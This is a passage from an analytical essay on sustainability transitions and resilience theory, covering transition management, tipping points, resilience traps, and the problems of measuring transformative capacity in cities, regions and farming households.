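The two descriptions complement each other. The cost model shows how much traffic would tip a route and what it would take to reverse the change, which the multi-level perspective does not. But the model assumes steamers are already at sea, so it cannot explain why anyone built them when they were worse than sailing ships, or why a government concerned about its mail paid for their development.

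### What counts as the system

The approaches also differ in what they study.

| | Resilience research | Multi-level perspective |
|---|---|---|
| The system | People and the ecosystems they depend on, often in one region | Technologies, rules and practices that serve a function, often across a country |
| Where novelty comes from | Reorganization after a disturbance, local trials, shadow networks | Niches |
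| How ecosystems enter | As part of the system, with feedbacks of their own | Mostly as pressure from outside, or as something the system damages |
| Who steers | Local networks and bridging organizations, along with governments | Nobody at the outset; firms, users and governments gradually align |

How the multi-level perspective treats ecosystems matters most in places like the Goulburn-Broken catchment. The perspective would explain well why irrigation is hard to abandon there, given the channels, factories and subsidies built around it. It accounts less well for the water table. If the water table is part of the system's surroundings, people in the system should be unable to change it in the short run, but they do change it by irrigating and pumping.

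Resilience studies of a single region have the opposite weakness. The farmer in the Murray-Darling Basin who replaces an orchard with solar panels is using a technology that people elsewhere spent decades making cheap. A model of the farm and its groundwater can show when the orchard fails, but it does little to explain why an affordable replacement exists.

### Replies to the critics

*The multi-level perspective on sustainability transitions* (Geels, 2011) responds to seven criticisms of the approach. Critics said that it neglects human agency, defines sociotechnical regimes too loosely, favors change from below, and uses the sociotechnical landscape as a catch-all for whatever the other levels leave out. They also questioned its style of explanation, its methods, and its hierarchy of levels.

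Geels and Schot had already answered several of these points in 2007. On agency, they replied that people maintain the rules of a sociotechnical regime by following them and can also change them, although this is hard to see in a summary of 50 years of history. On definitions, they said researchers must first choose what they are studying. For example, a switch from coal to gas may replace a sociotechnical regime for fuel while changing only one input to the electricity supply. They offered the four pathways in answer to the charge of favoring change from below. They also separated slow trends from sudden shocks, which makes the sociotechnical landscape less vague, though the category still covers very different things.

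Their defense of this style of explanation is less satisfying. They explain transitions through sequences of events rather than by measuring the effect of separate variables. This suits history, in which timing matters, but a flexible narrative can fit almost any outcome. Their four examples also cover only successes, as do most studies of deliberate transformation. Wesche and Hendriks (2026) report in the textbook *Understanding Sustainability Transitions* that hundreds of case studies have since helped researchers refine the theory. They say researchers now regard substitution as the exception, especially when a whole system changes, and pay more attention to established firms that change direction.

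### Setting a goal or letting one emerge

Transition management is an attempt to use these ideas in government. Officials bring together people from business, research and civil society, who agree on visions for at least 25 years ahead. They then run experiments, keep many options open and revise the visions as they learn.

In their 2010 paper, Folke and colleagues contrasted transition management, which sets a goal and steers towards it, with their own resilience approach, which lets the system's new identity emerge from interactions among people within and across scales. The approaches do differ, but less than this contrast suggests. Transition managers expect their visions to change, and the organizers in Kristianstad, a model case for resilience researchers, fixed their main goal in advance.

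The Dutch government adopted transition management for energy in the early 2000s. According to Kemp and Loorbach's *Dutch Policies to Manage the Transition to Sustainable Energy* (2005), the idea appealed to the government because it let different ministries pursue their own agendas. Seven platforms of people from companies, government, universities and civil society developed 31 paths, ranging from biomass electricity to greenhouses that produce energy. The government presented itself as a facilitator rather than a director.

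Established companies gained a larger role than the model intended. Kern and Smith (2008), in *Restructuring energy systems for sustainability?*, credited the project with considerable achievements but warned that the existing energy sector could capture it and undermine its original ambitions. Companies that profit from the present system have good reason to favor options that leave it intact, so this warning doesn't depend on the project's final results. By about 2010 the project's economic and environmental gains were still small, but that was too early to judge a policy with a 25-year horizon.

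An earlier Dutch energy transition went much faster. After a huge gas field was discovered at Slochteren in 1959, the government set out to move home heating from coal to natural gas. It negotiated a supply monopoly shared with Shell and Esso, and compensated the state mining company for closing its mines. The switch was complete by the end of the 1960s. The government had a clear goal, a cheap fuel that was ready to use, and large companies that stood to gain, while planners of a low-carbon energy supply in 2001 had only the clear goal.

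In *The Politics of Social-ecological Resilience and Sustainable Socio-technical Transitions*, Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling (2010) draw lessons for both fields from the reactions to transition management. They ask who governs a transformation, whose description of the system counts, and whose idea of sustainability takes priority. Neither setting a goal nor letting an identity emerge settles these questions. If no one sets a goal openly, the outcome may reflect who had the most money and land at the start, as it did at first in the Savé Valley.

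### Positive tipping points

More recently, researchers have looked for positive tipping points, at which a desirable change begins to sustain itself, so that a small extra push has a large effect. These resemble thresholds in resilience theory. In *Transformative Metrics* (2022), a collection on measuring such changes, editors Vélez-Cuartas and Romero-Goyeneche describe tipping points as qualitative changes after which new rules and practices become dominant. Franziska Mey and Johan Lilliestam propose indicators for them in the same book.

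German electricity is a well-measured test case for the idea. Wesche and Hendriks report that renewable sources supplied 3.6% of the country's electricity in 1990, 15.9% in 2009 and 44.6% in 2022. A 1990 law required utilities to buy renewable power at 90% of the retail price, and a later one guaranteed fixed payments for 20 years. Several feedbacks then helped renewables grow. Larger production made equipment cheaper, and the worldwide average cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by 85% between 2010 and 2020. Growth also created political allies. When the government tried to cut payments for renewable power in 1997, farmers, metalworkers, church groups and environmentalists helped defeat the proposal.

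Other feedbacks worked against growth. The surcharge that paid for renewables rose from 1.3 to 6.24 euro cents per kilowatt-hour between 2009 and 2014, which strengthened the opposition. Cheap Chinese panels bankrupted many German manufacturers, so solar power lost some of its appeal as industrial policy. The government lowered the payments and in 2017 replaced them with competitive bidding. Renewables continued to grow, which suggests they no longer depended on the original terms. But public support never ended, so the figures cannot show that growth had become self-sustaining.

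Fast growth is not enough to establish a tipping point. Let *s* be a technology's market share, and suppose that it spreads as users copy one another:

d*s*/d*t* = 0.3*s*(1 − *s*)

The share rises from 1% to 50% in about 15 years, and the curve looks dramatic. Yet the equation has no threshold, since any share above zero eventually grows to 100%. Now suppose that the technology spreads only where enough people already use it:

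d*s*/d*t* = *s*(1 − *s*)(*s* − 0.1)

The technology dies out if its market share is below 10% and takes over if it is above that. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what happens to a small market share when support stops. Data from successful technologies with continuous support rarely show this.

Another objection is that much of the existing system may remain unchanged after a tipping point. Wesche and Hendriks observe that solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars have spread quickly partly because people can adopt them without overhauling the existing system. Car sharing and whole-house renovation would change more, but have not become widespread. A country could therefore pass a tipping point for electric cars and keep the same roads, suburbs and traffic. The old technology may also persist longer than expected. Germany burned more hard coal and lignite during the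 energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, even as renewables continued to spread.

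## Does building resilience make transformation harder?

Building resilience can make transformation harder, especially when the money and effort go into protecting one particular arrangement. In 2004, Walker and colleagues expected a tension between keeping a desired system resilient and staying able to replace it, although they thought some of the same resources would help with both. Their examples of systems locked in until it was too late include salinized farmland, floodplains behind flood defenses, and forests where people put out fires over ever larger areas. In each case, protection worked for a long time before it failed.

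The tension between building resilience and transforming is still part of the theory. In *Resilience Science Must-Knows*, a guide for decision-makers, Norström, Queiroz and colleagues (2025) include a chapter titled *Resilience requires balancing the capacities to cope, adapt, and transform*. They explain that coping gives people time to adapt, and that adapting can prolong the life of a system, including a harmful one.

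### How protection can hold people in place

Relief payments can remove the pressure to change. If a government compensates fishers for every bad season, their families can pay the bills, but the boats also stay on the water while the fish decline, and the fishers' incomes no longer reflect the falling catches. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Insight #5 Social-ecological traps* (2016), such masking effects can aggravate a trap in which social and ecological feedbacks keep a system in a bad state. The effect depends largely on the conditions of the payment. Fishers have a reason to keep fishing if they lose the payment when they stop, whereas being able to keep it while they train for other work helps them leave.

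Past investment also favors the existing system. Suppose a dam costs $2 million a year to run, plus $3 million a year to repay its construction debt. An alternative that costs $4 million a year in total would have been the better choice at the start. Once the dam exists, the community has to repay the debt either way, so it compares $2 million with $4 million and keeps the dam. Each major upgrade can renew this advantage, as the irrigation subsidies in Australia probably did.

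The people who gain from a protected system have both a reason and the money to defend it. Political scientists call it path dependence when early moves in one direction encourage further moves the same way. Olsson and colleagues list institutions, incentives, power relations and worldviews among the barriers to leaving such a path, so changing the law may not be enough.

Learning can also make transformation harder if people only learn how to do the same thing better. Researchers distinguish three levels of learning. In a town behind a levee, single-loop learning happens when engineers find out how to build a stronger levee. Double-loop learning happens when the council questions the goal of keeping all water out, and perhaps decides to let some streets flood safely. Triple-loop learning changes the values behind that goal, such as putting existing property before everything else. Olsson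 and his co-authors think a transformation most likely needs triple-loop learning. If its engineers keep the levee working, the town may never reach that level.

Attachment to a place or an occupation may also create conflict. It can help people adapt where they are, since they have friends, local knowledge and a reason to look for solutions, but it may also make them unwilling to leave. Marshall, Park and colleagues (2012), in *Transformational capacity and the influence of place and identity*, looked for this effect among peanut farmers in Queensland. After 25 years of low rainfall, the industry's largest company had bought 11,700 hectares near Katherine, about 3,000 kilometers away, and was considering encouraging growers to move there. The researchers asked 69 farmers, or 88% of the state's peanut growers, about their attachment and four parts of their capacity to transform: perception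 of risk, planning skills, ability to cope, and interest in change.

Marshall and her co-authors report a strong negative correlation between attachment and the capacity to transform, but their figures show a weak one. Attachment was significantly related only to interest in change, with correlations of −0.27 for attachment to occupation and −0.25 for attachment to place. Each accounts for about 6% or 7% of the differences in interest between farmers. The questions about interest concerned climate change and new skills rather than moving. The farmers' answers about what they would do if peanuts no longer paid are better evidence. They ranked new growing methods and other crops well ahead of moving. The relocation plan ended in 2011.

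### Rigidity traps and poverty traps

In a rigidity trap, people and institutions keep a system going even though they recognize that it has to change. Tight connections and the suppression of new ideas prolong the old arrangement. Olsson and colleagues cite archaeological research on the Hohokam region of the US Southwest, where people's way of life had left them few alternatives. They stayed for generations despite worsening conditions and poor health, until their social and physical infrastructure fell apart. This interpretation may be shaped by hindsight, since archaeologists might now admire the same people for their resilience if conditions had improved.

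In a poverty trap, people are too loosely organized to solve their problems. Ten villages may each know something useful about a failing fishery but have no way to pool their knowledge or pay for a trial. Development economists use the term differently, for a household that stays poor because its assets are below a threshold. For example, a family without a boat may never save enough from casual work to buy one. *Traps and sustainable development in rural areas* (2017) says this view is often too narrow, since poverty also comes from interactions between social and environmental conditions.

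*Adaptive Capacity and Traps* (Carpenter and Brock, 2008) presents a mathematical model that covers both rigidity and poverty traps. The model concerns adaptive capacity, the ability of a system to adjust its responses as internal demands and outside pressures change. Adaptive capacity depends mainly on control, roughly how strongly the system regulates itself. Too much control reduces adaptive capacity by removing the flexibility that people need to adapt, and it increases the risk of a catastrophic breakdown. Too little control also reduces adaptive capacity, because people cannot concentrate ideas and resources on a problem.

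In the model, shocks and changes in internal demand produce bursts of adaptive capacity. A burst may fade, or it may grow strong enough to move the system out of a poverty trap. Chile's fishers fit this description because they already had a national confederation that could take advantage of the collapse of the loco fishery.

The model implies that the same reform can help one region and harm another. Firmer rules and a central office might rescue the ten villages, but in a bureaucracy that already suppresses new ideas they would make a breakdown more likely. The model also suggests that people who smooth out every disturbance may lose chances to escape. Shocks can still hurt the poor, because a drought that creates political energy can also kill a family's animals. Carpenter and Brock offer their model as a building block for more detailed ones, so it can't be used to determine how much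 control is best in any real region.

Søgaard Jørgensen, Delannoy and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about combining adaptive and transformative capacities, which they concluded complement each other. They compared 14 adaptive and nine transformative capacities with 14 global traps, such as short-term thinking and dependence on existing infrastructure. For each pair, they judged whether the trap could undermine the capacity and whether the capacity could counter the trap. They found that transformative capacities mainly countered traps linked to technology and the growth of complex societies, while adaptive capacities more often countered traps linked to the pace of change and global connections. However, these are the researchers' own judgments, based mainly on written summaries. Even if two capacities are complementary in general, spending on one can leave less money for the other.

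### Protection against the wrong shock

Specified resilience is the capacity of a particular part of a system to withstand a particular kind of shock. General resilience is the capacity to cope with shocks of all kinds, including unforeseen ones. A levee gives a town specified resilience to river floods. Savings and a variety of employers give it some general resilience, because they also help in an epidemic or if the main factory closes.

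A system fitted to common shocks can be fragile to rare ones. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle proposed that this happens because designers or natural selection optimize a system for high output despite known hazards. The system becomes very robust to those hazards, but its specialized structure is extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected changes. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives the example of living organisms, which withstand large changes in their surroundings but may easily die if a microscopic pathogen damages the mechanism that regulates them.

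The standard model of highly optimized tolerance is a forest divided by firebreaks. As a simplified illustration, suppose that a forest has 90 hectares in the west and 90 in the east, and that lightning starts 90% of fires in the west. The foresters can afford enough firebreaks to create 12 patches, and each fire burns the whole patch where it starts. With six patches of 15 hectares on each side, every fire burns 15 hectares. The average loss is lowest with nine small patches in the west and three large ones in the east:

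0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 hectares

If the lightning pattern reverses, the average fire burns 28 hectares in this optimized forest but still 15 in the evenly divided one. Even with years of records from the old climate, the foresters would have had no reason to regret their design.

*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) showed that a designer can reduce this danger by giving extra weight to avoiding ruin. In the example, the foresters could choose eight patches in the west and four in the east. The average loss would rise from 12 to about 12.4 hectares, but the largest possible fire would shrink from 30 hectares to 22.5. If the lightning pattern reversed, the average loss would be about 21 hectares instead of 28. The fragility therefore comes from minimizing the average loss with limited resources, and people can gain some protection against surprises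 by accepting a slightly higher average loss.

Suppressing ordinary variation can create a similar problem. Carpenter argues that variability "doesn't go away, it just goes somewhere else", as when levees stop small floods but make a large one worse (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2015). He recommends letting ecosystems vary more and trying out alternatives that seem safe. This can also prepare people for transformation by giving them experience with other arrangements.

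General resilience should conflict less with transformability than specified resilience does. A higher levee helps only the people who stay behind it, while training and savings help people whether they stay or leave. But general resilience doesn't guarantee change, because a rich and well-organized region can also put off a necessary transformation for longer than a poor one.

### A choice between staying and transforming

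An example with invented numbers can show when protecting the old system is sensible. Suppose a farming region earns $10 million a year, but each year there is a chance *p* of a collapse that permanently cuts its earnings to $2 million a year. It could instead pay $40 million once for a new economy that earns $9 million a year and cannot collapse. Payments come at the start of each year, and the region discounts the future at 4% a year.

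At that rate, $1 million a year forever is worth $26 million today. Transforming is therefore worth 9 × 26 − 40 = $194 million, and a collapsed region is worth 2 × 26 = $52 million. The value of staying, *V*, is this year's income plus the discounted value of next year's position:

*V* = 10 + [(1 − *p*)*V* + 52*p*]/1.04

Solving for *V* gives:

*V* = (10.4 + 52*p*)/(0.04 + *p*)

If *p* is 5%, staying is worth about $144 million, so the region should transform. If better water management lowers *p* to 1%, staying is worth about $218 million and becomes the better choice, provided the improvement costs less than about $24 million. The two options are equally valuable when *p* is near 1.9%. Resilience work can therefore rightly make transformation less attractive, because the region no longer needs it.

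The region's leaders can also misjudge the risk. If they believe that *p* is 1% but it is 3%, staying is worth only $171 million. They may not discover the error for a long time, since a region with a 3% yearly risk has a 54% chance of going 20 years without a collapse. Work that prevents only common shocks makes the mistake easier to make, because the leaders see fewer failures while the rare danger remains.

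Lock-in can trap even people who judge every risk correctly. Suppose the work lowers *p* from 5% to 2.5% but adds debts and equipment that raise the cost of transforming from $40 million to $60 million. Staying is now worth $180 million and transforming $174 million, so the region stays, even though transforming at the start would have been worth $194 million.

The result also depends on the assumption that collapse is permanent. If a collapsed region could still pay $40 million to move to the new economy, then with *p* at 5%, staying until it collapsed would be worth $223 million, more than transforming immediately. The ability to change after a collapse is worth about $79 million to a region that stays. This is a strong argument for keeping a reserve fund and teaching people other skills. But a real collapse may destroy the means of recovery, as it did for the settlers near the Shashe and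 Limpopo rivers who lost their livestock.

People who face the same risk can also reach different answers. At a discount rate of 8%, staying is worth more than transforming even when *p* is 5% (about $93 million against $82 million). A farmer who pays high interest on a loan may reasonably want to stay while a government that borrows at low interest wants the region to change. The calculation also doesn't show who receives the $9 million, and a worker who would lose her job may oppose a transformation that benefits the region as a whole.

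### Changing the parts to keep the whole

Folke and colleagues' 2010 argument about scale also addresses this conflict, since people can transform small parts of a system to keep the larger one resilient. The larger system can supply the experience and resources that the small parts need to change. A failed experiment in one place does limited damage.

The spread of no-till farming in Latin America shows how changing the way individual farms treat the soil can help a region go on producing grain. No-till farmers plant seeds through the remains of the last crop instead of plowing. A few farmers began trying the method in the early 1970s in southern Brazil, where heavy rain was washing soil off plowed fields. Farmers' associations passed on what they learned, manufacturers developed suitable planters, and cheaper herbicides made it easier to control weeds without a plow. By the late 2000s,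 no-till farming covered tens of millions of hectares, mainly in Brazil, Argentina and Paraguay.

Whether the farms were transformed is debatable. The layer of dead plants protects the soil and changes how it holds water, so some important feedbacks are new. But the farmers still grow soybeans and maize for the same markets, and someone who defines a farm by its products would call this adaptation, like the switch from sheep to goats. By that definition, the example shows only the undisputed point that adaptation at a small scale supports resilience at a larger one.

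Folke and colleagues' reply is weaker when the large-scale system is the problem. No-till methods made soybeans cheaper to grow and probably helped soy farming spread into savanna and dry forest. If the main concern is the loss of those ecosystems, innovations that keep the soy economy resilient may make matters worse. Similarly, wildlife tourism in the Savé Valley gave large private estates a new source of income while land remained unequally divided. Walker and his co-authors observed in 2004 that when change is desirable, it is generally at larger scales, and that people then have to overcome the system's resilience.

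Climate change supports the argument about scale but also shows its limit. Norström and colleagues point out that preserving the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that moves heat northward, requires transforming societies and economies. This fits the argument, since human economies are part of the larger Earth system they would help to keep stable. But a region that gives up cattle or coal can get money, technology and food from elsewhere while it changes. If the whole world economy has to change, it has no larger economy to draw on, and a failed experiment at that scale could harm everyone at once.

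## Can transformative capacity be measured?

Researchers can measure some of the conditions that plausibly help people transform a system, but they have not yet shown that places with higher scores are more likely to transform. They call these conditions transformative capacity and treat them as evidence of transformability, which nobody can observe directly. Their frameworks differ in whether they measure the capacity of a city, a region, a household or a single farmer.

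### Ten components for cities

Marc Wolfram, who studies urban planning, published a framework for cities in 2016 with ten components and 60 more detailed factors. *Urban transformative capacity* (Wolfram, Borgström and Farrelly, 2019) explains how the components fit together. Three describe the people involved: inclusive governance, leadership, and communities with the resources and freedom to act. Four describe what these people do: study how the city works, imagine different futures, experiment, and make successful innovations permanent. The eighth, social learning, brings the results back to the people who govern. The last two cover cooperation across scales, from the neighborhood to the nation, and between individuals, households and organizations.

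In this framework, transformative capacity comes from relationships and does not belong to any one person. A city with a gifted mayor may have little of it if nobody will work with her.

Katharina Hölscher and her colleagues instead sort capacities by purpose into four kinds, in a framework they applied to Rotterdam's climate policy. Stewarding strengthens people's knowledge of the system and their ability to organize themselves. Unlocking exposes and breaks down existing structures, transforming creates new ones, and orchestrating coordinates the people involved. A separate category for unlocking is useful because a city can be good at participation and learning without breaking down any existing structures.

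The frameworks overlap a good deal. *Enabling urban systems transformations* compares thirteen studies, including Wolfram's and Hölscher's, and finds that their lists fit easily under four headings: design, engagement, institutions and knowledge. This overlap shows that researchers who draw on much of the same literature agree about what ought to matter, but it is not evidence that cities with these qualities transform more often.

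Wolfram and his co-authors consider the framework better suited to self-assessment than to ranking cities, because cities differ so much in ecology, culture and wealth. In Changwon, Gwangju and Seoul, Wolfram had researchers and local stakeholders assess the components, and found major weaknesses in all of them. *Strengthening transformative capacities for urban sustainability* uses the same components to study waste reform in Battambang, Cambodia.

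### Four hundred city projects

*Transformative capacity and local action for urban sustainability* (Castán Broto, Trencher and colleagues, 2018) is the largest application. It used a database of 400 projects, policies and incentives in 225 cities, most of which local actors had presented as flagships of their city's approach to sustainability. Local governments led about half of them. The team judged whether the reports and websites behind each entry contained evidence for each of 18 criteria, which together cover Wolfram's ten components. The table gives some of the results.

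| Criterion | What counted as evidence | Share of initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Social needs | The initiative analyzed or addressed them | 35% |
| Participation | Residents or civic groups took a direct part in planning or decisions | 27% |
| Community autonomy | Residents gained skills, political access or independence | 24% |
| Leadership | Someone drove the work forward and brought others along | 12% |
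| Experiments | People tried out something radically different | 6% |
| Path dependence | The initiative tackled systemic barriers to change | 5% |
| Work across scales | It built capacity at more than one geographical or political level | 3.5% |
| Reflection and learning | Those involved reviewed how the work had gone | 0.75% |

The counts for all 18 criteria add up to 798, so the average initiative met only two of them. Castán Broto and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of transformative capacity, and that it may be unreasonable to expect every initiative to address every component.

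The result is a better guide to individual initiatives than to cities, because Wolfram's framework describes the city as a whole and the database has fewer than two initiatives per city. If a city had nine projects and each met two criteria that the others did not, the city would meet all 18, although each project would look weak on its own.

The scores also depend on what people wrote down. Only three initiatives showed evidence of reflection and learning, though the team acknowledges that others may have learned without reporting it. Housing projects did especially well, with 71% meeting the criterion for community autonomy. But several examples come from the website of the World Habitat Awards, where entrants have good reason to describe how they involved residents. Transport departments may publish budgets and timetables instead. Some of the difference between sectors is probably real,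 but the study cannot separate it from differences in reporting.

### Households and farmers

Many household surveys follow a scheme of three capacities that Christophe Béné and colleagues proposed in 2012. Absorptive capacity helps a household get through a mild shock without changing much. Adaptive capacity lets it make gradual adjustments when the shock is too great to absorb, and transformative capacity matters when adjustments are no longer enough. Survey teams build an index for each capacity. The transformative index typically includes access to markets, roads, public services and safety nets, along with responsive local government and women's say in decisions.

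These surveys usually test the capacities against how well families live after a shock. Smith and Frankenberger (2018), for example, studied food security after the 2014 floods in northern Bangladesh. This is a sensible way to test whether a capacity protects people, but it does not show whether the capacity helps them transform, since a family may eat well after a flood because it has kept its old livelihood.

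The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has a household resilience index with six dimensions: income and food, services, assistance, assets, adaptive capacity, and stability. It has no separate dimension for transformation. *The Resilience, Adaptation and Transformation Assessment Framework* (O'Connell, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes the index as useful for comparing groups of households but too limited for assessing a whole farming region.

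Nadine Marshall and her co-authors measured individual farmers' capacity to transform in *Transformational capacity and the influence of place and identity*, the study of Queensland's peanut growers. They asked each farmer to rate 14 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered four dimensions, including risk and interest in change, that researchers had previously developed to measure adaptive capacity.

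Some of the statements are a poor fit for transformation. In one, farmers rate how much they agree that they would completely change how they manage their property "in order to survive as a farmer". A farmer who strongly agrees scores higher on transformative capacity, even though the answer expresses a wish to stay in farming.

*Transformational capacity in Australian peanut farmers for better climate adaptation* (Marshall, Dowd and colleagues, 2013) used the answers of the same 69 farmers and rated their capacity as relatively high on all four dimensions. This rating is generous, because the cutoff was 2.5, although the middle of the scale is 3, and four of the 14 average answers did not meet even that cutoff.

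In the second paper, farmers with a businesslike approach also scored higher on managing risk (a correlation of 0.66), and those who used irrigation scored higher on planning skills (0.63). Farmers with strong networks scored higher on three dimensions. All of a farmer's answers came from one interview, so some of these correlations may reflect how confident the farmer felt that day. Irrigation is also a questionable sign of readiness to transform, because shared channels tie farmers in the Goulburn-Broken catchment firmly to their present business.

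Nobody reported following the farmers to see whether high scorers were more likely to move or change occupation. The company dropped its relocation plan, so the farmers never had to make the choice that had prompted the survey.

### RAPTA

The Resilience, Adaptation Pathways and Transformation Assessment (RAPTA) is a method for assessing a whole region or designing a project in it. According to *A resilience approach to conservation and development*, scientific advisers to the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects, commissioned it from CSIRO. Deborah O'Connell, Brian Walker, Nick Abel and Nicky Grigg wrote the founding report, dated 2015. Walker and Abel had also worked on the 2009 assessment of the Goulburn-Broken.

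People who use RAPTA start by describing the system. They agree on its boundaries, what they want from it, which shocks could hit it, who governs it and how its main variables affect one another. They then look for other regimes, judge general resilience, and estimate how close the controlling variables are to their thresholds. If adapting no longer looks sufficient, they assess transformability. O’Connell and colleagues list ten possible indicators:

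1. Enough influential people are willing to change their values and agree on the need for change.
2. Other ways of using the region's resources are feasible and attractive.
3. Social networks are open to change and connect different groups and scales.
4. Local groups have the power to start and carry out changes.
5. People have ways to negotiate a fair division of costs and benefits.
6. Leaders at several levels could promote radical change.
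7. People can combine local and scientific knowledge and learn from it.
8. Unconventional ideas can get support and money.
9. People can change the rules, especially those on resource use.
10. They can take money out of the existing system and invest it in a new one.

Assessors summarize their findings in a grid. A desirable region that is far from its thresholds and has high general resilience needs only monitoring. One that is near its thresholds and has low general resilience needs urgent action, which could mean building resilience or, if an unwanted shift is inevitable, transformability. The grid has no separate row or column for transformability, so it is better at identifying regions that may need to transform than regions that are able to.

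In 2015 the grid was still tentative. Participants at a workshop in Sydney had found an earlier version too complicated, and nobody had tried the revised one in the field. The report's trials of the wider method were desk studies of rice farming in Thailand and mixed farming in Niger, done by two researchers who did not know either region. O'Connell and her co-authors acknowledge that these studies lacked rigor and depth.

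CSIRO's *Examples of applying RAPTA* lists later uses of the method, including a food security project in Ethiopia and a course on disaster planning for officials in Tonga. Some teams applied it thoroughly and others only in part. CSIRO's 2019 guide, *Resilience Adaptation Pathways and Transformation Approach*, lets users choose which modules to use and in what order. This makes RAPTA more practical, but regions that used different modules cannot easily compare their results.

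O'Connell and colleagues describe general resilience and transformability as "concepts that cannot be measured", for which assessors have to use rules of thumb and proxies.

### The COP30 indicators

Governments adopted 59 voluntary indicators of progress on adaptation at COP30, the UN climate conference held in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025. The indicators follow 11 targets that governments agreed on two years earlier. Seven targets cover water, food, health, ecosystems, infrastructure, poverty and cultural heritage, and four cover the stages of adaptation, from assessing risks to monitoring results.

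None of the 11 targets concerns the capacity to transform. A country could report good progress on all of them without revealing whether a drying farm district could change its water rights or find another source of income. The indicators are therefore a poor substitute for a measure of transformative capacity, though this isn't a fault, since they are meant to track adaptation as a whole.

Adding more indicators would not necessarily help. In a guide for governments, the NAP Global Network (2026), which supports national adaptation planning, favors a few well-designed indicators and warns that they are only as useful as the monitoring system around them.

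### A capacity that people have not used

Assessors can easily overlook unused capacity. For example, an assessor who visited Chile's fishers in 1985 could have missed their suppressed national confederation or judged it too weak to matter.

O'Connell and her co-authors count willingness to change as part of transformability, and say that transformability will be low where people are satisfied with a resilient system. By that rule, a contented region becomes more transformable as soon as trouble starts, even if nobody has gained a skill or changed a law. But they also say that such a region may already have many of the other attributes. Scoring willingness and ability separately would be clearer, because a crisis can change willingness in weeks, while ability may take decades to build.

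Estimates of transformability are likely to vary over time and between assessors, since political and economic opportunities come and go quickly. Two careful assessors could disagree about the same region because one assessed it before an election and the other after.

Even a good index can look useless if researchers ignore windows of opportunity. Suppose 50 regions score high on an index and another 50 score low. Over ten years, a window opens in ten regions of each group. Five of the ten high-scoring regions with a window transform, but only one of the ten low-scoring ones does. The high-scoring regions were five times as likely to use a window, yet the index seems to have failed because 45 of the 50 high-scoring regions did not transform.

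### Capacity to change or capacity to cope?

O'Connell and colleagues acknowledge that transformability and general resilience share many attributes. The networks, local power, fair negotiation, leadership and learning that they list would also help a region recover from a flood and carry on as before. They point out that leadership can work against transformation if a strong group of leaders benefits from the present system.

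The other frameworks have the same problem.

| Framework | Whose capacity | Something that raises the score | How it could preserve the old system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfram | A city's | An organization connects residents with officials | Together they defend a declining industry |
| Hölscher | A city's | Officials understand the river better | They build a stronger levee |
| Surveys after Béné | A household's | A road reaches the village | The family sells more of the same crop |
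| RAPTA | A region's | Networks reach the national government | Farmers use them to keep their subsidies |
| Marshall | A farmer's | The farmer is good at planning | The farm survives another drought |

An average score can completely hide the difference between general resilience and transformative capacity. Suppose an assessor scores each of RAPTA's ten attributes from 1 to 5. One region gets 5 on the five attributes that also support general resilience and 1 on the other five. A second region gets the reverse. Both average 3, but the first is well prepared to stay as it is. The second has alternatives, money and the power to change its rules, but lacks the trust and networks to organize a change.

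Wolfram and his co-authors point to a way of separating transformative capacity from adaptive capacity. Accounts of transformative capacity generally include everything that adaptation requires, but add the ability to dismantle an existing system and build a viable alternative. An index should give these two abilities the most weight, yet some of the items closest to them were among the rarest in the study of 400 initiatives.

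Recent work has not resolved this difficulty. The 2026 study of global traps by Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues treats the two kinds of capacity separately but does not score any particular place.

### Activity and results

Many indicators record what people have done, which is easier to check than what they could do. A city can earn a point for participation by holding ten public workshops, even if the council ignores every suggestion, while a city that could bring the same people together within a week gets nothing if it has never needed to. To guard against empty promises, Castán Broto and colleagues did not count vague mentions of public involvement, and they counted experiments only if they were actual trials rather than plans. These rules make the scores more reliable as a record of activity, but they exclude any capacity that people have not yet used.

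Other criteria come close to measuring transformation itself. An initiative earned one point if it led to new regulation and another if its methods became normal practice. Both are reasonable signs of success, but if researchers include them in an index of transformative capacity and then find that high-scoring cities have changed more, part of the correlation will come from how they built the index.

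The best way to check a measure of transformative capacity would be to score many places in advance and see which ones later transform. None of the studies described above did this. Wolfram and his co-authors noted in 2019 that all the cases in their collection were at an early stage of transformation, and they left the link between capacity and outcomes to future research. They also did not claim that a city with high capacity would necessarily transform.

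### Scoring Kristianstad and the Goulburn-Broken

The two regions show how hard such a forecast would be. The scores below are only illustrative and use six items from Wolfram's framework. A score of 0 means little or no evidence, 1 means some, and 2 means clear evidence.

| Item | Kristianstad, early 1989 | Goulburn-Broken, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediaries | 1 | 2 |
| Leadership | 2 | 1 |
| Understanding of the system | 1 | 2 |
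| Shared vision of a different future | 1 | 0 |
| Experiments with radical alternatives | 0 | 1 |
| Work across levels of government | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 8 |

Kristianstad scores well on leadership because of its organizer, Sven-Erik Magnusson, but gets no points for experiments because the pilot meadow came only after the municipality's decision. The Goulburn-Broken scores highly for its established catchment authority, research on its thresholds, and joint projects with governments. It gets a point for experiments because of water trading, although most farms kept irrigating. The region had no shared picture of life without irrigation.

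Judging by the totals, the Goulburn-Broken was more likely to transform than Kristianstad. However, only Kristianstad transformed, and the change was limited to how it governed its wetland.

Combining the scores differently changes the result. Counting only leadership and vision puts Kristianstad ahead by 3 to 1, but it is easy to pick the right items when the outcome is known. If the lowest-scoring item sets the limit, both regions score 0, and the index predicts that neither will transform.

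Hindsight affects the individual scores too. Kristianstad gets a 2 for leadership largely because Magnusson's plan succeeded. An assessor in 1988 might have seen only a man with a museum background and no official mandate, and given a 0 instead, which would have made the total 4.

The forecast may have been right about capacity. The Goulburn-Broken could have been quite capable of transforming, but most of its people did not want to, and it's still unclear whether they needed to. The two cases also involve changes of very different size, and setting up a small municipal office takes much less capacity than replacing a region's main industry. A capacity score therefore means little unless it is tied to a specific transformation.

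### What a defensible set would contain

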